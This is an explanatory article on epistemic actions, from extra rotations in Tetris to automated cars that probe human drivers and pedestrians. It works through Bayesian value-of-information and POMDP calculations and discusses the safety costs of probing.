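# Epistemic and Goal-Directed Actions Between Agents: Probing, Signalling and the Cost of Finding Out

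## Acting to learn and acting to get things done

A driver on a slip road wants to join a lane of heavy traffic. The gap in front of one approaching car is short, and that car's driver may or may not make room. The merging driver can pull out on a guess, wait for a longer gap, or edge towards the lane to see whether the other car drops back or closes up, and merge only if it drops back.

Edging over brings the car slightly nearer to the lane, but the driver does it mainly to find out what someone else intends. Cognitive scientists call this an *epistemic action*, meaning an action taken mainly to gain information or to make a problem easier to solve. A *pragmatic action*, or goal-directed action, is one that an agent takes to get closer to its goal. (An agent is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software.) Getting this sort of information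 usually takes time, and on a road it can also involve some risk. An agent that shares a space or a task with others therefore keeps facing the merging driver's choice of whether to act on a guess, hold back, or try to find out more.

Engineers who build automated cars have seen planners fail both by being too cautious and by being too confident that other drivers will yield. A planner that ignores how other drivers react may never merge into dense traffic, as Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In one simulated merge in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), rival planners were too confident that an approaching car would yield, which led to a collision, while the planner that probed first completed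 the merge. This is a single run that the successful planner's developers chose as an illustration, but it shows how a wrong guess about another driver can lead to a collision.

### The extra turns in Tetris

The distinction comes from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), a study of people playing the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen ten squares wide and thirty high. The player can shift a falling piece left or right, turn it by 90 degrees, or drop it to the bottom. A filled row disappears and earns points. Unfilled rows pile up, and the game ends when the pile blocks the top of the screen. As the score rises, the time a piece takes to fall one square shrinks from about 200 milliseconds to about 100.

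Tetris made a good test case because it is fast. Players have so little time that they should make only the moves needed to place a piece, so if they use keystrokes to find things out even here, people probably do the same almost everywhere. The effect of each move is also easy to track, because every keystroke takes the piece either nearer to its final position or further from it.

Kirsh and Maglio wrote a program called RoboTetris as a model to test against. It was based on the standard account of skilled behaviour, in which an agent perceives, thinks and then acts. Before pressing a key, the program registers an image of the screen, picks out the important features of the piece and of the surface below, searches for the best place to put the piece, and works out the shortest series of keystrokes that will get it there. Each piece arrives in a random orientation and, over many pieces, is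 equally likely to end in any orientation. Under this model, a shape with four distinct orientations should therefore need zero, one, two or three turns with equal probability, an average of 1.5.

People turned the pieces more than that, and they also turned them too soon. Rotation became common 400 to 600 milliseconds after a piece appeared, but it occasionally began before 100 milliseconds, when part of the piece was still hidden above the top edge and nobody could have decided where to put it.

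A defender of the standard account can reply that the surplus turns are just false starts, made because players start moving on a first guess and correct it later. Kirsh and Maglio found this implausible because it would waste too much time. Pieces in their version turned in only one direction, so a player who overshot had to turn the piece up to three more times, which added somewhere between 75 and 750 milliseconds. Skilled players would hardly keep losing that much time to early guesses that were so often wrong.

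Kirsh and Maglio's own explanation was that turning a piece helps the player think. For example, turning a piece while it is still emerging reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds before they would have come into view. They tested this explanation using half-hidden pieces that look alike. Some of these start in different columns, so players could identify them by column, while others start in the same column and can only be told apart by turning them. Players turned the second kind more often, and turned the first kind no more than pieces that were never ambiguous. Yet in interviews, no player reported noticing that pieces start in different columns. This pattern is hard to explain if early turning is merely a head start on placing the piece.

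Turning a piece can also replace mental effort. To see whether it would fit a hole the other way up, a player can imagine it turned or press a key and look. Kirsh and Maglio put the keystroke at as little as 100 milliseconds for a quarter-turn, and mental rotation at 800 to 1,200. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on a pilot test with three players, who saw two pieces side by side and pressed a button to show whether they matched or were mirror images. Those response times include looking at both pieces, comparing them and choosing a button, so the mental turn alone presumably takes less time. The keystroke is plausibly still faster, and holding an imagined shape in mind also uses up memory, but the raw numbers probably overstate the keystroke's speed advantage.

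In the clearest case, which is also rarer, players sometimes moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it from high up. This cannot be progress, since it takes the piece away from the column where the player wants it, but it lets the player count squares from the wall and confirm the column before committing. The habit preceded only about 1% of drops, and those drops averaged 19 to 20 squares, against 13 to 16 for ordinary drops. A check is more useful when the piece is higher, because it is harder to judge by eye what lies beneath it.

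Kirsh and Maglio based their formal definition on cases like these. They defined an epistemic action as a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition, by reducing the memory a mental task needs, the number of steps in it, or the chance of a mistake. Examples include leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder and sorting the nuts and bolts before assembling something. They granted that one movement can serve both epistemic and practical purposes, and that it is often hard to say how much it serves each. They also explained the idea in economic terms, drawing on George Stigler's 1961 work on shoppers. Someone looking for a cheap camera should keep visiting shops until the expected saving from one more visit falls to the cost of the walk. Similarly, a player should use a keystroke to find something out when the answer is worth more than the time it takes.

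### What happens as players improve

Kirsh and Maglio expected experts to make more of these moves than beginners. *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh, 1996) offered evidence from two first-time players, who each practised for about 20 hours. For the player whose results it details, the share of pieces that received surplus turns rose from 4% in the beginner phase to 5% and then 7%.

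A much larger study, *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011), found the reverse. ("Complementary action" is Kirsh's later term for epistemic action.) The researchers held Tetris tournaments at a fan convention two years running and recorded 173 games by 59 players, whose best qualifying scores ran from 867 points to 236,305. They wrote five rules, of varying strictness, for spotting possible epistemic moves in the game logs. The two stricter rules for sideways movement count pieces that go to a wall and come back. No player who scored over 100,000 points made such moves with more than 2% of pieces. The strongest player, in a game of more than a million points, turned a piece past all its distinct orientations once in 1,281 pieces.

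Under the looser rules, such moves became more common from the weakest players to the moderately good ones, then less common as skill increased further. This may reconcile the two studies. Destefano and colleagues estimated that 20 hours of practice would have taken the earlier players only to the second lowest of the five skill bands, where these moves were still becoming more common. But this pattern is uncertain, because the looser rules also count slips and changes of mind. A player who heads for one spot, sees a better one and turns back produces the same record as a player who was checking. The tournament version also showed every piece whole from the start, so rotating a piece early could not help reveal its shape.

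There is good evidence that people make epistemic moves in Tetris, but little good evidence that experts depend on them. Players make fewer of these moves as they improve, which we should have expected from the shopping analogy. The mental work gets faster with practice, so a keystroke that replaces it is no longer worth the time.

A Tetris player could, in principle, work out mentally most of what they learn by turning a fully visible piece. Other facts cannot be worked out by thinking alone. Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or right arm, depending on which of two mazes the agent is in, and the starting point is too dark to tell the mazes apart. A coloured cue at the foot of the T identifies the maze. Under the pragmatic plan, the agent goes straight to one arm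 and initially fails half the time. Under the epistemic plan, it first goes to the foot, away from both arms, to read the cue, and then collects the reward.

The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, a single quantity that credits both reward and information. It went to look at the cue on trial after trial. The maze stayed the same, so by the eighteenth trial the agent was sure enough to skip the detour. Here too, the agent stopped looking when it was no longer useful, this time because there was nothing left to learn.

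### When the unknown is another agent

Neither a maze nor a Tetris piece reacts to the player who examines it. Kirsh and Maglio thought rotating a piece to examine it was worthwhile because the rotate key always has the same effect. Another driver does react, and the merging driver wants to see how. A *probe* is an epistemic action that provokes a response from another agent in order to learn something about that agent.

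The planner that Zhu and colleagues built shows why provoking a response can be necessary. It models every other driver as either cautious or aggressive, but cannot directly observe which. As long as the merging car stays out of a certain stretch of road ahead of the other car, both kinds of driver cruise at their preferred speeds, so watching them doesn't reveal how they would respond to a merge. To tell them apart, the merging car has to move into that stretch while still in the neighbouring lane. A cautious driver then slows to below the merging car's speed and opens a gap, while an aggressive one speeds up to close it.

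The planner looks ahead over a tree of possible futures and tracks what it would have learned along each branch. In simulation, it probes without being scripted to, because what it learns improves a later choice enough to make the manoeuvre worthwhile. The simulation has only two kinds of driver, though, each following a known rule. A real driver may hesitate, or brake for a reason unrelated to the car alongside.

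The merging driver might also want the other driver to know that a merge is coming. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive inference*, use the term *social epistemic action* for what an agent does to reduce someone else's uncertainty, such as taking a longer route because it makes the destination easier to guess. Unlike a probe, which informs the agent that makes it, a social epistemic action takes effort from one agent and informs another. This matters when weighing effort against benefit, because the agent that acts benefits only if the other then does something useful.

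A single movement can both get something done and help the agent learn. *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) explains that creeping forward at a four-way stop shows other drivers which way a car is about to go. The driver can watch at the same time to see who holds back. Google originally programmed its cars to come to a complete stop. In 12 of the 16 minor accidents involving them, a human driver ran into the back of the car, and Groden suggested that this was possibly because the cars were too cautious. Google set about making them creep forward at stops.

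A *signal* is a movement, gesture, light or utterance from which another agent can infer something about the sender. Researchers sort signals into implicit and explicit ones, and for a long time they did so loosely. In a 2020 framework for road traffic, Markkula et al. made the distinction testable by asking whether the behaviour also affects the sender's own movement or perception. *Implicit communication* has such an effect. A car that slows down to yield is changing its own movement, and other people can read the slowing as a message. A driver who looks at a pedestrian is gathering information, and the pedestrian can see that the driver has noticed. *Explicit communication* serves only as a message. It includes indicators, horns, flashed headlights, hand waves and the light panels that some designers fit to automated cars to tell pedestrians what the car will do.

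The test does not depend on whether the sender meant to communicate. Someone walking towards a crossing reveals an intention to cross whether they want to or not. This suits a subject in which nobody can see intentions directly, but it means that implicit communication is not necessarily a social epistemic action. A car that brakes only to avoid a collision is communicating too. A human driver's head and eyes show where the driver is looking, but an automated car's sensors generally do not turn visibly towards what they detect, so under this framework the car can communicate implicitly only through its movement.

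Road users seem to communicate mostly through movement. *The interACT project*, from the University of Leeds, reported that road users rarely communicated explicitly at the sites its researchers observed. This was mostly consistent across sites, though explicit communication was marginally more common at lower speeds in a station car park.

Either kind of signal works by changing what the receiver thinks. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) sets out the steps explicitly, with one driver's plan shaping a signal and the signal changing the other driver's belief. Anyone who builds such a model has to decide which signals to include, how a plan turns into a signal, and how far a given signal should shift the belief. There is standard mathematics for the last step, which can also be used to work out whether a probe is worth making.

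### Putting a price on a probe

A *belief*, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot observe. For the merging driver it might be very simple: a 50% chance that the other driver will yield and a 50% chance of the opposite. When new evidence arrives, *Bayes' rule* gives the updated belief:

P(yields | evidence) = P(evidence | yields) × P(yields) / P(evidence)

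Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Evidence that is equally likely under every possibility leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is why the cars in Zhu and colleagues' model learn nothing about another driver while they keep their distance.

Suppose that going is worth +10 to a driver if the other driver yields and −30 if not, and that waiting is worth 0. The driver can also probe, which subtracts 1 from the payoff and reads the other driver correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the other would yield. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with any others.

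At a 50% chance of yielding, going immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so waiting, which is worth 0, is better. If the driver probes first, the reading is favourable half the time, and Bayes' rule then raises the chance of yielding to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Going is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so the driver goes. The other half of the time, the reading is unfavourable and the chance of yielding drops to 10%. Going would then be worth −26, so the driver waits for 0. On average, probing first is worth half of 6, or 3, which leaves 2 after subtracting 1 for the probe, compared with 0 for waiting and −10 for going without probing.

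The 3 is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in payoff from choosing after an observation instead of before it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual definition for a risk-neutral decision-maker like this driver, which is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. There are competing definitions for people who are risk-averse. The merging calculation depends only on the payoffs and the odds, not on how the driver reasons. Kirsh and Maglio noticed that their Tetris players were different in this respect, because the value of rotating a piece depends on which mental step it saves the player at that moment.

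A second way to measure a probe looks only at the belief. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is, and for a belief b over several possibilities s it is

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

in units called bits (with natural logarithms the unit is the nat). Complete certainty has an entropy of zero. Even odds between two possibilities have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a belief of 90% to 10% has about 0.47. *Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy after an observation. In the example both readings leave the driver 90% sure of one answer or the other, so the probe takes the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 and the gain is about 0.53 bits.

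Now suppose the driver starts out 98% sure that the other agent will yield. Going is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2. A probe would still give the driver about 0.05 bits of information on average. But even an unfavourable reading would only lower the chance of yielding to about 84%, and going beats waiting whenever that chance is above 75%, so the driver would go whatever the probe showed. The information would therefore add nothing to the expected payoff, and probing would reduce it by 1.

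The same arithmetic at other starting beliefs gives the table below, in which waiting is always worth 0.

| Chance that the other driver yields | Worth of going now | Worth of probing first, cost included | Value of information, before cost | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −22 | −1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50% | −10 | 2 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 85% | 4 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.29 |
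| 98% | 9.2 | 8.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

Probing is the best of the three options when the chance of yielding is between one third and about 93%. Below that range the driver should wait, and above it the driver should go.

Information gain and the value of information are different quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. The gain is largest at even odds, where the driver is least certain whether the other will yield. The value is largest at a 75% chance of yielding, where going and waiting are equally good and either reading decides between them. Information gain does not depend on payoffs. If a failed merge had a payoff of −300 instead of −30, going would be worth 9 − 30 = −21 even after a favourable reading at even odds. The driver would wait whatever the reading, so the probe would be worthless, though it would still yield 0.53 bits. Information that is no use for this merge might help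 with a later one, in which case its value should be calculated over both. Within a single merge, a car that ranked probes by bits would test a driver with a 20% chance of yielding before one with an 85% chance, even though the first probe could not change its decision and the second is worth 3.2.

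## A driverless car that tests whether a driver is paying attention

Some planners rank probes at least partly by how many bits of information they yield. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) rewarded a simulated driverless car for reducing its uncertainty about a nearby human driver. The car nudged into people's lanes, braked in front of them and inched into intersections, then observed how they responded.

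The hidden variable is whether the other driver is attentive or distracted. The car can observe the other vehicle's position, speed and heading, but it cannot detect a phone in the driver's hand. Earlier robots mostly estimated a person's state by passive observation, then planned using that estimate. Sadigh and colleagues knew of one exception, a method by Nikolaidis and colleagues that worked only with a finite set of states and actions. Driving needed a different method because its states and actions are continuous.

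### How the car plans a probe

To choose a probe, the car must predict how each type of driver would react to it. Sadigh and colleagues based these predictions on *reward functions*, which score each manoeuvre by how well it suits the driver's preferences. Their function adds up weighted terms for staying on the road and near the middle of the lane, making progress, avoiding extreme steering and acceleration, and keeping clear of other vehicles. They set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain recorded driving. The recordings came from a driving simulator in which several automated cars followed fixed routes.

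This gave them one generic driver. They made the two types by hand, giving the attentive driver a high weight on avoiding collisions and the distracted driver a lower one.

People don't always do what scores highest, so the next step turns rewards into probabilities. An action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls:

P(action | driver type) ∝ exp(reward of that action for that type)

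Suppose the car nudges towards the next lane, and the driver there can either brake or hold speed. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that braking is worth 2 points more than holding speed to an attentive driver and 1 point less to a distracted one. The attentive driver then brakes with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and the distracted driver with probability 27%. If the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, then by Bayes' rule the chance rises to 77% if the driver brakes and falls to 14% if the driver holds speed. On average, the nudge yields about 0.3 bits of information about whether the driver is attentive, whereas staying in lane would have yielded almost none.

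At each step, the car tries to maximise

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

where bₜ is its belief before the driver reacts and bₜ₊₁ its belief afterwards. The difference between the two entropies is the information gain. The last term is the reward for ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ (lambda) sets its weight.

The car plans over a short horizon. It takes a candidate sequence of steering and acceleration, works out each driver type's best reaction, and calculates how uncertain it would be at the end, averaging over the two types according to its current belief. Over several steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, so only the first and last matter. The car then adjusts the sequence to improve the score. To make this fast enough, Sadigh and colleagues derived a formula for how the driver's best reaction shifts when the car's plan shifts slightly, which the optimiser uses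 to find which way to change the plan. After acting and observing the reaction, the car updates its belief and plans again. Nudging scores well because the two types of driver should react to it very differently, so the car does it without being programmed to.

Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Bits and driving rewards have no common unit, so λ sets the weight of driving reward relative to information, and the method does not determine its value. The car will disturb other drivers for a little information when λ is low and will hardly probe when λ is high. The information term also rewards probes that could not change what the car does next, such as one by the merging driver who was already 98% sure.

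### Three probes and eight drivers

In the first scenario, the two cars travel side by side on a highway and the automated car nudges into the person's lane. An attentive driver reacts clearly, slowing down if timid or speeding up if aggressive, while a distracted driver may keep the same speed and end up closer to the automated car. In the second, the automated car brakes in front of the person's car. An attentive driver slows down and avoids a collision, while a distracted driver has more trouble keeping a safe distance. In the third, the automated car inches forward at an intersection, and only an attentive driver slows down.

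For comparison, a passive car only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever it happened to observe. Depending on the scenario, it kept to its lane, drove straight on, or waited at the intersection. In simulation, the active car's belief was more accurate in all three scenarios and with both types of driver, and the passive car sometimes mistook one type for the other. These conditions were close to ideal for probing because the simulated drivers followed the same reward functions that the car used to predict them.

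Sadigh and colleagues then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, all with a licence and at least two years' experience, to drive a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove with both the active and the passive car, once while attentive and once while distracted. They had to watch the road and avoid collisions on the attentive drives, and they played a game on a mobile phone on the distracted ones. The researchers recorded the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive throughout each drive.

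That probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures pool the active and passive cars, so they don't show what probing added. Sadigh and colleagues compare the two cars in graphs and significance tests but don't give an average for each. The active car assigned a higher probability of attention than the passive car when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted (p < 0.0001 for every contrast). With only eight participants, p-values this small presumably reflect many moment-by-moment readings from the same few drives, and they are weak evidence of how other drivers would react.

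The active car also changed its behavior as it learned. With distracted drivers, it moved back into its own lane, braked less hard, or stopped at the intersection and backed up to make room. The passive car had no merge to complete, so although the experiment shows that probing can identify drivers better, it doesn't show whether probing helps a car arrive sooner.

### What the driver model leaves out

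Drivers can look down at a phone at any moment, but Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed throughout the encounter. A car that makes this assumption will be slow to notice a lapse. Suppose the car starts at even odds, and each reaction it observes is three times as likely from an attentive driver as from a distracted one. After five reactions, it calculates odds of 243 to 1 that the driver is attentive. If the driver then picks up a phone, and each new reaction is three times as likely from a distracted driver, the car needs five more observations just to return to even odds.

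The probe may also change the driver. Sadigh and colleagues raise the possibility that a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when a robot probes. A distracted driver might also look up, and the probe would then have changed the attention it was meant to measure.

They also modelled the driver as knowing the car's whole plan in advance. This avoids an endless regress in which each side guesses what the other is guessing, but a real driver sees a nudge only once it has begun. The assumption is especially unrealistic for distracted drivers. In the model, they know exactly what the car is about to do but care less about hitting it, whereas a person on a phone cares just as much but notices too late. This may not matter much for telling distracted drivers from attentive ones, as long as the distracted ones react less, as the distracted participants did. It matters more for safety, because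 the car uses the same model to judge how close it can go. In a related experiment in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a car merged in front of people to make them slow down. They did, but not exactly as the model predicted.

Sadigh and colleagues first set up the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden and must be inferred. A full solution would probe whenever the expected information justified it, with no need for λ, but they considered it too slow to compute. They claim only that their method gives better estimates of the driver's state, not that it comes closer to solving the POMDP. Later researchers have used the method as a baseline for planners that probe to finish a task.

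In the 2017 thesis, λ multiplies the information gain instead of the goal reward, so a larger λ means more probing. The thesis also reports that cars got dangerously close to the human's vehicle and sometimes hit it or left the road. Sadigh attributed this to the car's ordinary reward function, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, and not to the information term. This is only partly reassuring, because the ordinary reward is supposed to keep the car safe while it probes.

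In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues combined this work with their research on influencing other drivers. They found that probing improved efficiency as well as estimation. Their car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through, or reverses to make the other car go first.

### When attention changes

In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues dropped the assumption that a person's state is fixed. In their study, an automated car occasionally asks its driver to identify an object on the road. The car can also ask about an object it has already recognised, to check or restore the driver's attention.

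An online experiment tested this with 39 people, who played a ten-minute game that showed the car from above. A new object appeared every ten seconds, and players had four seconds to answer any question about it. For part of the game they also had to solve arithmetic problems, which slowed their answers by an average of 364 milliseconds and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. When players were doing arithmetic, an attention question ten seconds before a real one made them answer the real one 154 milliseconds faster, or about 7%. It had no significant effect when players had no arithmetic to do, and it did not significantly improve accuracy in either case.

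Pant and colleagues then fitted a model with two levels of attention, in which a question can move the driver from the lower level to the higher, and used it to work out when the car should ask. In simulation, the resulting policy raised the share of correct answers from 92.8% to 98.2%, with fewer than one attention question for each real one. A simpler rule, which asked whenever the driver was probably inattentive, asked almost three per real question and reached 95.9%. The human players, however, showed no clear gain in accuracy. The researchers again chose the penalty for asking an attention question, here 0.01 points, compared with up to 1 point for a correct answer to a real question.

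In the game, the probe changes the state it measures, which makes the reading harder to interpret. A fast answer could mean that the driver was already attentive, or that the question has just made them attentive. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, makes a similar point about newer vehicles that can converse with their drivers. Such a vehicle helps shape the behaviour it observes, so established findings about attention may not apply. Feng would judge these systems by whether drivers understand them, rely on them appropriately and can act in time.

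### Newer planners that probe other drivers

Research on probing other motorists has largely kept the structure of the 2016 method. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) had a simulated car probe a driver to learn their preferences and then use those preferences to influence the driver. Their driver model was still static, an assumption they suggested relaxing in future work.

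*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) gives the car a more detailed belief about the other driver. The belief covers whether the driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and how the driver might carry out that intention, for example by yielding gradually or braking suddenly. The car still earns a reward for reducing entropy, weighted at 0.5, the value that did best in trials. The paper also adds a limit on risk. The car simulates 100 possible futures, averages the penalties for the worst five, and rejects a manoeuvre if that average is too high.

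They ran their planner and three older ones, each 500 times in a lane merge and 500 times at an intersection without signals. Two of the older planners probe, the 2023 one and another by Gadginmath and colleagues (2025). The third, by Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, limits risk without probing.

| Planner | Probes | Limits risk | Successful merges | Average time to merge | Average gap to other vehicle | Successful crossings |
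|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lyu and Dolan | Yes | No | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m | 78% |
| Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour | No | Yes | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m | 84% |
| Gadginmath and colleagues | Yes | No | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m | 88% |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m | 94% |

Chakravarty and colleagues credit their results to the combination of probing, a detailed belief and a risk limit. The planners differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show how much each of these contributed. Probing alone doesn't guarantee better performance, since the planner that never probes beat the 2023 planner on success and speed in both settings. The simulated drivers also reacted predictably to every probe, which real drivers will not do.

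Human drivers may probe each other too. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to recorded highway lane changes. The model includes one reward for making one's own intentions clear and another for "inquiry", meaning actions that should draw an informative response. For lane changes that the driver had to make, the full model's error in predicting positions three seconds ahead was 1.46 metres on scenes held back for testing. The error was 1.57 metres without the inquiry reward and 1.72 metres without either reward.

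This is weak evidence that drivers in general probe. Removing the reward for clear intentions worsened the model about as much as removing the inquiry term, and the average weight on inquiry across drivers was close to zero. The inquiry term probably helps because some drivers seek a response and others avoid one.

### What a probe costs the other driver

In the 2016 objective, the other driver's interests count only through the car's reward for avoiding collisions. The car's reward does not fall when the other driver has to brake, is startled or loses a few seconds. If it did, the car would presumably probe less.

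The braking probe is most dangerous when the driver behind is distracted, which is what it tests for. If that driver is 30 metres back and looks at a phone for three seconds, the gap shrinks by about 9 metres when the car in front has slowed by 3 metres per second, and by 24 metres when it has slowed by 8. The gentler probe is safer but gives the car less information, because an attentive driver might not react to it either. The car can brake less once the driver seems distracted, as it did with the eight participants, but it has to start braking before it can detect this.

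In simulations, Chakravarty and colleagues' planner left the smallest gaps of the four planners. They describe these gaps as deliberate, and as safe because the risk limit still applied. The planner failed in 4% of merges and 6% of crossings. They report that dense, fast traffic left the car little room to probe usefully, so it sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed. The way a planner measures information can also affect safety. When Li and colleagues replaced their inquiry reward with one that gave too little weight to how unlikely extreme reactions were, a simulated car collided during a lane change. They suggest that the new reward made it probe more aggressively.

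There is less evidence on whether drivers would accept being probed. Sadigh and colleagues did not test this, and warned that people might not always react well. Li and colleagues came closer when they paired ten drivers in linked simulators and asked them to rate each other's trustworthiness and road rage. Higher road-rage ratings were associated with less clearly expressed intentions. But the drivers were interacting with other people, not driverless cars, and nobody asked them about being probed. In an online survey by Pant and colleagues, 45 of 56 people said they would want their own car to ask non-critical questions if this helped them respond better in a critical situation. That is encouraging for cars that question their own drivers, who stand to benefit, but a driver in the next lane would be nudged without explanation and usually without benefit.

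A probe can also help the other driver. In one of the thesis simulations, the car tests whether a driver alongside intends to merge into its lane. It slows down and shifts away, which opens a space, and a driver who wants to merge starts to move over. The driver finishes the merge sooner than with a passive car, even though the car isn't rewarded for helping. Here the car itself gives up some speed and room to get the information.

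## A car and a pedestrian working out who goes first

Sadigh and colleagues added a separate reward for information because a full POMDP solution, which would have made it unnecessary, was too slow to compute. *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, 2020) tried POMDP planning on a smaller problem, in which a car and one pedestrian approach a crossing without signals and it is unclear who will go first. The car earns a reward for moving quickly and takes a large penalty if both are on the crossing at once, but it earns no reward for knowing what the pedestrian intends.

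### A first model with nothing hidden

Hsu (2019), in *Vehicle-Pedestrian Implicit Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Plans*, began with a simpler model, a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can observe the whole state. The car could observe the pedestrian's position and speed, and the model treated all pedestrians as one type. At each step, the car could drive at 10 metres per second and earn 10 points, drive at 5 metres per second and earn 5, or stop and lose 10.

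With a collision penalty of 1,000 points, the car stopped for a cautious pedestrian who had already stopped for it, and neither went. When Hsu cut the penalty to 160, the car went ahead of the cautious pedestrian but also drove onto the crossing while a reckless one was there. An intermediate penalty might have worked better, but a car that cannot tell the two kinds of pedestrian apart is still likely to wait too long for cautious pedestrians or take too many risks with reckless ones.

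### The parts of the model

A POMDP has states, actions, observations, transitions and a reward. In the 2020 model, the *state* contains the position and speed of both the car and the pedestrian. It also contains whether the pedestrian currently intends to cross first and whether the pedestrian is reckless or cautious, neither of which the car can see. The car has to infer both, although Hsu and colleagues describe the crossing intention as their single source of uncertainty.

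The car's *actions* in simulation are to slow down by 1 metre per second, hold its speed, or speed up by 0.5 metres per second. Its *observations* are the two positions and speeds, and its readings of the pedestrian become more accurate as the car gets closer. The *reward* is the one described above.

The *transitions* are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The important ones concern the pedestrian's intention, which depends mainly on how soon the car will arrive. This table gives the chance that, at the next step, the pedestrian will intend to go first.

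| Time before the car arrives | Pedestrian | Intended to go first | Intended to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Reckless | 90% | 86% |
| Long | Cautious | 74% | 70% |
| Short | Reckless | 30% | 26% |
| Short | Cautious | 14% | 10% |

Hsu and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and suggest that psychological experiments could supply better ones. With their numbers, the pedestrian's previous intention changes the probability by only 4 percentage points and recklessness by 16, while the time gap, which the car controls through its speed, changes it by 60. So how the car approaches largely determines the intention it is trying to infer. Hsu and colleagues accept this and count influencing the pedestrian as one way of becoming surer who will cross first.

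The intention then affects how the pedestrian walks. Pedestrians who intend to go first walk at a normal 1.4 metres per second if they would finish crossing more than two seconds before the car arrives. Otherwise they hurry, at up to 2.5 metres per second. Those who intend to wait stop at the kerb, unless they could cross at a normal pace before the car arrives. When the car is far away or has stopped, pedestrians with either intention walk at 1.4 metres per second, so the car has to keep approaching to tell them apart.

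### Why the plan already counts the benefit of learning

A POMDP planner chooses actions according to its belief, and it knows that the belief will change. The value of a belief b is

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the average immediate reward for action a, and γ (gamma) makes later rewards count slightly less. For each possible observation o, b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the car sees o. The car chooses its next action after seeing o, so V(b′) is the value of the best choice given b′. An action that distinguishes the pedestrian's two possible intentions lets the car respond differently to each, which raises the average value.

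Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car thinks the pedestrian is equally likely to go or wait. Driving through is worth 10 if the pedestrian waits and −1,000 if the pedestrian goes, and stopping is worth 0. If the car slows down now, it learns nothing and has to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it takes a penalty of 1 for having to brake harder later, but the pedestrian reacts by either stopping or hurrying, which shows the car whether it can drive through. It can do so half the time, which is worth 5 on average, or 4 after the penalty. The car therefore keeps its speed, even though its reward has no term for gaining information.

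The car's choice depends on the updated belief b′. If the planner assumed that its belief would stay at 50%, it would expect to stop in either case. Keeping its speed would then be worth −1, so the car would hang back.

### What the car did

In simulation, the pedestrian started 4.2 metres from the crossing at normal walking pace and the car started 14 metres away at 3 metres per second. The pedestrian would reach the crossing after 3 seconds and the car 1.7 seconds later, while the pedestrian was still on it. A program called DESPOT chose each action by sampling 500 ways the encounter could unfold and searching up to 100 steps ahead.

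In an earlier field study by Schneemann and Gohl, human drivers usually slowed down first in such situations and watched what the pedestrian did. The simulated car instead kept going fairly fast. A cautious pedestrian responded by slowing down and let the car go first, while a reckless one sped up. In the runs that Hsu and colleagues show, the car and the pedestrian were never on the crossing together, and the car's belief settled on the correct type of pedestrian.

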